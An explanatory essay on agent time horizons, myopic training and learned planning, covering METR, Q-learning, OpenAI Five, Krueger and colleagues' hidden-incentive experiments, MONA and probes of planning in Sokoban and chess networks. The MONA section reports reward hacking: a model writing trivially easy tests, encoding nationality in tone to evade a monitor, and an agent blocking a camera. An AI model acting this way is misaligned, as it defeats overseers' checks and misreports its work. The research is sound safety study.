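METR says that its time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work by itself. The two are easy to confuse because AI companies usually mean that a model can work for a long time without help when they call it "long-horizon", as OpenAI did in the title of its July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run for days on a thousand unrelated one-hour problems, which METR would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

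The time horizon also does not measure how far ahead a model looks. For example, an agent might do a job made up of steps that each take a person one minute. It examines the work so far, chooses the next step and gets it right with probability p. If a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this falls to one half at 69 steps, so the agent's time horizon is 69 minutes. With p = 0.999, the horizon is about ten times longer, at 693 minutes, although the agent still considers only the next step.

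The number of steps is ln 0.5 / ln p. The half-life of a discount factor γ has the same formula, but p is the chance of getting a step right, whereas γ is the weight given to a later reward. Correcting mistakes also lengthens the time horizon. If the agent with p = 0.99 repairs half its errors before they do damage, its horizon doubles to about 138 minutes.

This example fits part of what METR has found. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. Better reasoning might include more look-ahead, but we can't tell from a longer time horizon how much of the improvement came from look-ahead.

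Real agents fail less randomly than the one in the example. METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% would have the same result in all six attempts. The time horizon therefore depends heavily on which kinds of task a model can do, as well as on how often it makes mistakes.

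However, METR chooses longer tasks that can't easily be divided into independent pieces, so a model that succeeds has at least avoided early decisions that would have made success impossible. The model might have avoided them through good habits. Writing tests before changing a program can save hours later, and a model can learn to do this from examples without predicting the particular error a test will catch.

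To find the behavioural horizon on the decision-time reading, an experimenter would have to change a late consequence and check whether an early choice changes. For example, two versions of a programming job could differ only in whether the finished program must handle a hundred records or a million. If the model organises the data differently from the start, a requirement that matters only at the end has affected one of its first decisions. The experimenter could not learn this from the model's success rate on either version alone.

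## How far-reaching behaviour arises without planning

A policy's early choices can serve a late payoff even if the policy never predicts that payoff. Training then has to link the choices to the payoff, and it can do so in at least three ways. It can store the value of each situation for the policy to look up. An outer process can select policies that do well over a longer period than the training objective counts. The policy can also learn to copy a teacher who looked ahead.

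### How a distant reward reaches the first step

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a table with one number for every action in every state. After each step, it updates the entry for the action that the agent has just taken:

new entry = old entry + α × (reward + γ × best entry in the next state − old entry)

The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, determines how far the entry moves. With α = 1, the new entry is the reward plus γ times the best entry in the next state.

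Suppose an agent learns the corridor this way, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and every entry starting at zero. It takes the coin once, then walks to the prize four times while exploring.

| | Cell 1: coin | Cell 1: right | Cell 2: right | Cell 3: right | Cell 4: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After taking the coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After walk 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After walk 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
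| After walk 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After walk 4 | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first walk, only the last step earns anything, so only the entry for the fourth cell changes. On the second walk, the third cell's entry becomes 0.9 because the next cell's entry is now 1. The prize's value moves back one cell per walk. After the fourth walk, stepping right from the first cell has a higher entry than taking the coin, so the agent walks to the prize whenever it picks the higher entry.

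Before that, an agent that always picked the higher entry would take the coin every time, so the agent must make all four walks by exploring. A common way to explore is to act at random on a fixed share of turns. If that share is 10%, the agent steps right from the first cell in 5% of its runs, so four walks take about 80 runs on average. A lower learning rate also slows learning. With α = 0.5, it takes nine walks for the first cell's entry to pass 0.5.

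The agent does not forecast the walk while learning, and once trained it only reads its table. This makes it slow to adapt when the prize changes. If the prize falls to 0.2 and the agent keeps learning, the lower value also moves back one cell per walk. The agent walks to the reduced prize four times before the first cell's entry drops to 0.146 and it takes the coin. An agent with a model of the corridor could switch after seeing the new prize once.

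### The same mechanism over thousands of steps

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play Dota 2, chose 7.5 actions per second, or about 20,000 per game. OpenAI (2018) reported that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a higher value, 1 − 1/6300.

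| γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time | 1/(1 − γ) in game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 0.99984 | 4,366 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO, and the longest half-life in the paper that introduced it was half a second. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally believed that much longer horizons would require fundamentally new methods, such as dividing a task into subtasks and learning to choose among them. OpenAI instead ran PPO at a very large scale. The system started with random parameters, learned by playing against itself and used no search.

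In Dota 2, the value of a reward passed back to earlier moments in the game much as the prize's value does in the corridor. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the training machines sent off experience in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the game to end. With each action, the network also produced an estimate of value, which stood in for the rewards that had not yet arrived. When training adjusted the network's memory, it traced errors back through only 16 steps, or about 2 seconds. A reward several minutes away could still affect an early decision, because the value estimates passed it back over many updates. A skilled agent played better when the team resumed its training with a longer horizon, up to the longest horizons they tried, which were between 6 and 12 minutes.

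In June 2018, OpenAI described an early version of OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, that already made sacrifices that paid off later. It repeatedly gave up the part of the map that was safest for its own side in order to control the part that was safest for its opponents. A professional commentator said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play. The system also passed up gold to attack towers as a group. In April 2019 the final version beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues include 3,140 abandoned games in its 7,215 wins.

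Distant rewards explain only part of this far-reaching play. The designers also rewarded nearer events, such as kills and collecting resources. An earlier one-on-one version learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level when OpenAI trained it only on winning and losing. Hand-written rules also set the order in which heroes acquired items and abilities, choices whose benefits come later in the game.

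In 2018 OpenAI said that OpenAI Five had learned "long-term planning". Good play alone isn't enough to show that the system plans in Sutton and Barto's sense, but it could do so without a search program. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* reports signs of planning inside the network, with subgoals appearing in its internal state minutes before the system acted on them. OpenAI Five therefore shows that designers can get far-reaching play without building in a planner. The corridor table is a better example of an agent that doesn't plan at all, because we can read every number in it.

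### Stored values in ravens and apes

Biologists have a similar difficulty with animals that prepare for the future. In a 2006 study by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos chose between a tool that would later get them food and three useless objects. They waited in another room for 1 or 14 hours before they could use what they chose. Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar study on ravens in 2017, with delays of 15 minutes or 17 hours. In some trials, the ravens could take a small piece of food immediately instead of the tool. Both teams concluded that the animals planned flexibly.

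Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a learner that only stores values. It has two kinds of memory: v, the value of a behaviour towards a stimulus, and w, the value of the stimulus itself. After the learner sees a stimulus, acts and meets the next stimulus, it updates both:

- change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)
- change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

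Here u′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a tool, and w′ is the value that the next stimulus has acquired through learning. Learned value moves back from the food to the apparatus that dispenses it, and then to the tool, so the learner is not limited to repeating behaviours that food follows immediately. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. For example, a click can reward a rabbit that has often heard one just before being fed.

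Lind set the value of the good food at 6, the small reward at 2, the learning rate at 0.2 and the starting value of every behaviour at 1. If we ignore the small cost he attached to each behaviour, the value of picking up the tool rises to about 3.1 after eight rewarded trials and almost 6 after 35. The ravens had at least eight training trials with the tool and 35 with a token they could exchange for food. A simulated raven therefore tends to pass up the small reward by the time the test begins, much as the corridor agent passes up the coin.

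The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies. Simulated animals mostly chose the useful objects, and ravens did better than apes, who had less training. When Lind removed w, the learner never came to prefer the tool and increasingly took the small reward. However, real ravens did better with the tool than simulated ones. In the last ape experiment, where the apes got the food without using the tool, they brought the right tool back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted.

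These results show that stored values could have produced the behaviour, but not that they did. Lind claims only that we can't rule them out. Because the animals also earned food during the tests, they could learn from them, so he recommends withholding rewards at that stage. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans saved objects to trade for food, concedes that an ape may have picked the right object simply because training had reinforced it so heavily. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that association cannot explain all intelligent behaviour in birds. For example, chicks can find their way around a barrier without prior experience. That is evidence for some other mechanism in chicks, but it doesn't show which mechanism the ravens used.

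Part of the dispute is about definitions. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, although it can't simulate different outcomes or mentally travel in time. A definition based only on results can't distinguish an animal that imagines using the tool from one that has learned to value it.

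### Selection over a longer period than the objective counts

In the corridor, Dota 2 and the raven simulations, the learning rule gives weight to later rewards. A policy can also come to serve later rewards when its training objective gives them no weight at all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their version, the agent's opponent is its own previous move:

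| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. A learner with γ = 0 should still defect.

The policy is a single number, which a formula converts into the probability of defecting. The agent observes nothing, not even its own last move. Krueger and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. With γ = 0, the agents almost always learned to defect.

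The researchers then added population-based training, which many developers use to tune learning rates and other settings. It trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' settings. The inner algorithm still had γ = 0, and population-based training ranked each learner only by its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate more than they defected.

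With T above 1, a learner that has been defecting usually reaches the last step just after a defection, so it earns at most −0.5, while one that has been cooperating earns 0 or more. The inner algorithm pushes each learner towards defection, but the outer one keeps replacing the defectors. A comment under the essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this as selecting whole policies instead of individual actions.

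It is more surprising that the agents also cooperated when T was 1, since selection then took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and no inner learning:

1. One agent switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so selection copies it over one of them.
2. The copy takes over an environment where the last move was to cooperate, so it also earns 0.5. The original defector now follows its own defection and earns −0.5. Selection replaces it with a copy of the new defector, which changes nothing.
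3. Both defectors now earn −0.5 while the three cooperators earn 0. Selection starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

Under the same rules, all five agents are cooperating again after two more replacements that change a policy. Each defector does well in its first round but badly enough in later rounds that selection removes it.

Krueger and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over the last T steps. This algorithm produced cooperation only when T was above 1. Selecting over a longer period is therefore enough to produce cooperation, while the result of population-based training at T = 1 depends on the link between an agent's current policy and its previous move.

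They also tried to remove the effect by moving the learners to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner's cooperation then benefits the next learner to arrive, so cooperating no longer helps the cooperator survive. This brought cooperation close to its original level, although with only 10 learners and T = 1 it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

This experiment shows that a policy can behave in a far-reaching way without foresight. The policy gives up 0.5 now and gains 1 in the next round, but it is a single number with no inputs, so it can't contain a prediction of the next round. On the training reading, its behavioural horizon is longer than the inner objective's. On the decision-time reading, later consequences make no difference, because the policy can't respond to them.

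A second experiment simulated news recommendation. Showing a user an article increased the user's interest in similar articles, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender learned only to predict the current click. Adding population-based training made its predictions more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training produced a larger change only above 60% accuracy. The simulation was built so that recommendations change users, so it can't show how much this happens on real services. Moving the recommenders between groups of users had worked as a remedy in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't help here.

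Developers can apply this kind of selection without intending to. If a company trains several recommenders to predict the next click and keeps the one whose users are most active a month later, it is selecting for effects over a month. It is unclear whether such selection has much effect. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent selection to see an effect, whereas a company might compare a handful of versions a few times a year.

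### Cooperation through correlation alone

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without any outer algorithm. They trained agents with Q-learning and γ = 0, so each entry in the table was the average reward an action had earned. The agent usually chose the action with the higher average, but acted at random on 10% of rounds. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would learn to defect. However, its previous move is usually the same as its current one. While the agent is mostly cooperating, cooperation earns close to 0, because it nearly always follows cooperation. Occasionally the agent defects at random and earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the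 agent starts to defect regularly. Its first defection earns 0.5, but each later one follows a defection and earns −0.5, so the average for defecting soon falls and the agent returns to cooperating. The two averages stay close together, and the agent never makes most of the defections that would have shown the advantage of defecting.

The agent's averages mix up the effect of its current move with the effect of its previous one, because the two moves tend to occur together. Krueger and colleagues describe this informally as reasoning that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so its reward should be higher, but the agent does no such reasoning.

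The result is fragile. Over 30 runs, only 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. To get even this, the researchers had to start each agent after a cooperative move and give it an artificial memory of having earned −0.5 by defecting. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, though, cooperation could last, and the researchers still saw it in runs of 50,000 steps. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore does not guarantee that the trained policy will do whatever is best for the current step.

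### Teachers who look ahead

Imitation is an even simpler way to get far-reaching behaviour from short-sighted training. Suppose a teacher who knows about the prize shows a learner which move to make in the first cell, and the learner earns a point for making the same move. The learner steps right, even though its training doesn't include the prize and each point depends on a single move. The teacher chose the move by looking ahead, but the learner may have copied it without looking ahead itself.

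Language models learn in much this way when they train to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in human-written text. Writers often prepare for what comes later. A detective novelist mentions an unlocked window in the second chapter because the murderer will turn out to have used it. A model that has seen many such novels may put an unlocked window in the second chapter of its own story without having chosen a murderer. The same is true of a network that learns to predict a chess program's moves. The program may have searched twenty moves ahead, but training checks only whether the network predicted the next move.

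An imitator that has memorised its teacher's moves won't react if the prize gets smaller, and it has nothing to copy in situations the teacher never met.

A teacher can instead judge the learner's own actions, as in a training method from Google DeepMind that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not have wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise

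immediate reward + expected discounted sum of later rewards

MONA chooses actions to maximise

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give it without observing the action's results.

In the corridor, the agent's foresight comes from the overseer, as do any mistakes in it. An overseer who knows about the prize might assign an approval of 0.73 to the first step right and 0 to taking the coin. The totals are then 0.73 and 0.5, so the agent steps right even though its training counts only one step. If the overseer doesn't know about the prize and gives both actions an approval of 0, the agent learns to take the coin. This happens even if the agent has often reached the prize while exploring, because the prize never counts towards the first step.

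Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this arrangement. If the approval equals the expected return from following an optimal policy after the action, the MONA agent is optimal too. If it equals the expected return from following some expert's policy after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent trained on one step at a time can therefore outperform the expert it learns from, which a perfect imitator can't do.

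#### What MONA did in three experiments

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, and its programs passed them but often failed to solve the problem. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

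Another experiment used made-up loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in the applications made the ordinary model's decisions much less accurate but did not affect the MONA model's decisions.

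The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice by first pushing one in front of the camera. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

In all three, the two methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let rewards from later steps influence earlier ones. Writing easy tests earns nothing extra until the program passes them, so a model trained on each step's reward alone has no incentive to write them.

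Far-reaching strategies returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The model being trained still optimised one step at a time, but it again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the later decision was now part of its immediate score.

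#### The limits of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its current action. And if the overseer fails to see why an action is good, the agent won't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. Partly for this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

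They also do not guarantee that an agent trained in this way will avoid multi-step hacks. It might take the first step of one by accident because that step looked good by itself. A longer optimisation horizon does not always increase total reward either. In one of their examples, an agent earns 91 when it optimises one step at a time and −91 when it optimises two. The three experiments are small. The two with language models have only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three so that a multi-step hack was available.

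### Myopic training and myopic cognition

MONA limits what training rewards but doesn't directly limit what the network computes when it acts. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger call the first kind of limit myopic training and the second myopic cognition. They argue that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. They also say it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

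Training can be myopic in two senses. It is myopic per step if it rewards each action only for its immediate result, as with γ = 0 or MONA. It is myopic per episode if it counts all rewards up to the end of an episode but none after it. Ordinary training in the corridor with γ = 0.9 is myopic only per episode, because the prize counts towards the first move but nothing in the next run does.

Per-step myopia is stricter when steps are smaller. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In their programming experiment, a whole set of tests was one step, and the model could write up to 4,096 tokens at a time. Training that is myopic in this sense still rewards a model for planning its whole answer. The researchers therefore advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

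Xu and Hubinger illustrate per-episode myopia with a button that gives an agent 1 point now but costs it 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. They describe several ways in which such an agent might still refrain:

- **Its decisions resemble those of its predecessor.** The agent might reason that if it refrains, the agent in the previous episode, which thinks in the same way, probably refrained too. It would then give up 1 point but avoid losing 10.
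- **It doesn't know when it is acting.** Suppose that pressing the button instead costs 10 points in every episode after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point, it expects to lose more than it gains by pressing.
- **It has a different goal.** An agent whose only goal is never to press the button is myopic, since it considers only its current action.

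The first of these leads to the same behaviour as that of the Q-learning agents that cooperated, but for a different reason. Xu and Hubinger's agent reasons about how its decisions relate to those of its predecessor, while the Q-learning agents only keep two averages. The last example shows that we can infer little from myopia alone. Any sequence of actions perfectly serves some myopic goal, just as any given policy is optimal for every γ under a suitably chosen reward.

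Myopic training may also produce a network that plans. Suppose a teacher who discounts by 0.9 per step shows a learner what to do in 1,000 different corridors, with ten possible coins, ten possible prizes and ten possible lengths. The learner is still scored on one move at a time. It could memorise 1,000 answers. It could also learn to multiply the prize by 0.9 for each step of delay and compare the result with the coin, which takes far less memory and works in new corridors. A learner that does this chooses its move by predicting the payoff. Although training never rewarded it for reaching a prize, looking ahead may be the best way to copy a teacher who looks ahead.

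The same argument applies to predicting text that people planned, or moves that a chess program found by searching. Next-token training may even encourage preparation more directly. In the transformer networks behind most language models, training on errors in predicting later words also adjusts the calculations the network makes at earlier words. An agent trained with MONA might likewise learn to make its own forecasts, because they help it predict what the overseer will approve. Farquhar and colleagues cite a related objection to myopic training, raised by Richard Ngo in 2020, as a warning that a network may learn to optimise by itself.

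How often this happens depends on the network and the data. A large network with few examples can memorise them, and rough rules such as "walk if the prize is big" may be right in most corridors. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside some language models and game-playing networks, but the training objective alone would not have been enough to predict where it would appear. A learner that memorised every answer and one that calculates each answer make exactly the same moves in the 1,000 corridors that the teacher demonstrated.

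## Foresight: what it is, how it is tested, and what has been found inside networks

An agent has foresight if, when it decides what to do, it uses predictions of what its actions will lead to, and those predictions affect which action it takes. An experimenter can tell a learner that calculates its moves from one that memorised them only by changing the situation in a way that training did not cover, or by examining what the network computes.

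Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, instead call the mechanism "look-ahead" and its effect "foresight". They consider a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they prefer to judge planning by behaviour. Judging by behaviour is reasonable if we only want a capable agent. But an imitator and a planner may behave differently once circumstances change, and to predict what each will do then, we need to know how it chooses.

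A stored value, such as the corridor agent's 0.73, is a borderline case of foresight. It predicts only how much reward will follow, so the agent can't correct it when it gets information that the prize has changed. We therefore count only predictions of events, such as reaching the prize, as foresight.

### Look-ahead, search and planning

Look-ahead means representing future states or actions at decision time and using those representations to make the present choice. In the simplest kind, the agent represents only a single sequence of future steps. A corridor agent that steps right because it represents the walk to the prize is looking ahead, even if it never considers the coin.

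Search means comparing several possible courses of action. The agent predicts what would follow from taking the coin and from walking, then picks the action with the better result. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. It defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions.

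Planning is look-ahead in which an agent compares or assembles courses of action before choosing one. An agent can assemble a plan without comparing it with others, for example by working backwards from a goal. To reach the fifth cell in a row, it must step right from the fourth; to reach the fourth, it must step right from the third, and so on back to its current position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning somewhat more strictly, saying that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does.

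Papers often report evidence for one of these abilities as evidence for another. For example, a network may represent its next three moves without ever evaluating any alternatives.

### The outcome-change test

Psychologists have a test for foresight in animals that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much to develop. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by feeding it to the rat elsewhere and then making the rat ill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing does.

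If the rat now presses less than rats whose food is still attractive, it has combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having. A rat that presses as much as before is acting out of habit. Rats usually press less if they have had moderate training but often keep pressing if they have had extensive training, so the same behaviour can come from foresight at one stage and habit at another.

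For the equivalent test on the corridor agent, we finish training it and then tell it, before its first move, that the prize is gone. It gets no retraining or practice walk. Or we can change the route instead of the prize, by telling the agent that a wall now stands between the third and fourth cells.

| How the agent chooses | The prize is gone | A wall blocks the way |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up "right" in a table | Walks | Walks |
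| Compares the stored values 0.5 and 0.73 | Walks | Walks |
| Combines stored predictions of where it will end up with current rewards | Takes the coin | Walks |
| Simulates the corridor step by step | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |

The agent that stores predictions of where it will end up uses a method called the successor representation. For each action, it learns how often it will reach each cell afterwards, discounted for delay. For stepping right from the first cell, the figure for the prize cell is 0.729. The agent multiplies this by the prize's current value, so the walk is worth 0.729 when the prize is worth 1 and nothing when the prize is gone. In the second case it takes the coin, without simulating any steps. But it learned the figure by walking through an open corridor, and being told about a new wall doesn't change it. This agent has limited foresight and cannot plan, so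 a thorough test has to change routes as well as rewards.

The test works only if the agent can take in the news and hasn't already stored a response to it, as an agent trained in corridors with different signs might have. A sentence is enough to give a language model the news, but it is hard to be sure that its training text contained no similar sentence.

Failing the test is also ambiguous. The agent may not have understood the message, or it may have predicted the empty cell correctly and walked anyway because something else in the network determined its choice.

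### Extra time and edited futures

Another test gives the agent more time before it must act. A lookup table returns the same entry however long it has, but a planner can use the time to extend or correct its plan. The benefit should be largest where early mistakes are irreversible. Better performance with more time only suggests planning, however, because a network might also need the time to process a complicated scene.

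Researchers can get more direct evidence by editing a network's representation of the future. They first train a probe, a small program that learns to read a piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. Even if a probe can read the agent's future moves, the network might not use that information, or the probe might have computed it itself. The researchers therefore change the activations to represent a different future and check whether the agent acts accordingly.

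If we found the activations in a corridor agent that represent "there is a prize at the end", we could erase them and see whether the agent takes the coin. Any large change might disturb the network, so the experiment also needs a control, such as a random change of the same size. It helps to predict a specific new action rather than just any change.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

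Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck and the level is lost. Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. The network keeps a memory for every square of the grid and runs its layers several times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search routine.

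After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate possible futures. The test levels were new, so memorised moves can't explain this result, but good rules of thumb might. A standard image-recognition design also solved 96% of the levels.

The network also solved considerably more levels when Guez and colleagues let it process the opening position for longer before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that six extra processing steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain came largely from avoiding early mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

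#### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the trained network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step cost it reward. They tested whether the circling served to delay the first push until the plan was ready:

- Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
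- When they trained new networks that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, the networks stood still more, while the total time spent circling or standing still hardly changed.

The plan that probes could read from the network also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them. Circling therefore seems to be a learned way of gaining time. Training would reinforce circling in positions where it tended to prevent an irreversible mistake, even if the network didn't represent that it needed time.

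#### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's plan inside its network. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the network's activations for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the picture of the board instead, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own moves.

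The readings for the whole board, taken together, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. While the agent was forced to wait for five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it later did. In some levels, the first route looked short but was blocked, and a longer one that worked replaced it.

To test whether the routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. The agent normally took the short way. They edited its activations to represent that it would never use the squares on the short way and would start along the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. They tried 200 levels of each type and used random edits of similar size as a control.

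| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control was needed because random edits alone often sent the agent the long way. The targeted edits still worked much better, especially in the last layer. Bush and colleagues also examined the network at many points during training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plan well.

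These levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version on difficult standard levels, with a more precise editing method. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the direction of a push changed the agent's behaviour as intended 49% of the time on average. Some directions would have got the box stuck, so they also counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own path worked much less often, so the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

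When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead. A network following a list of moves fixed at the start of the level could not have done this.

#### How the plan gets built

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from that square. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

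The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks a first step next to each box and each target.
2. Its weights extend each route by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
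4. Where two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Understanding the mechanism let the researchers adapt the agent to a larger board. When they multiplied the weights that lengthen routes by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Whether this is search depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues say it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that it held several plans at the same time, and they could not read a value for each plan from the network. The mechanism described in 2025 explains both views. The network drops blocked routes and favors stronger ones, but it doesn't need to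 estimate the value of each complete plan to do this.

The network assembles a course of action from predictions of what its pushes will do, and its moves depend on the result. This meets the definition of planning above, although the network has only 1.29 million parameters and learned by model-free training. Model-free training therefore does not rule out foresight at decision time.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

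Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. Even so, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

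Strong play from a single pass might come from recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. Jenner and colleagues therefore collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

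Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this easy to test. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position, chosen so that Leela would prefer a different move but the weaker network would hardly react. They then copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original position. When that square was the destination of the player's second move, such as h4, the average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential ordinary square, the corresponding drop was to about 37%.

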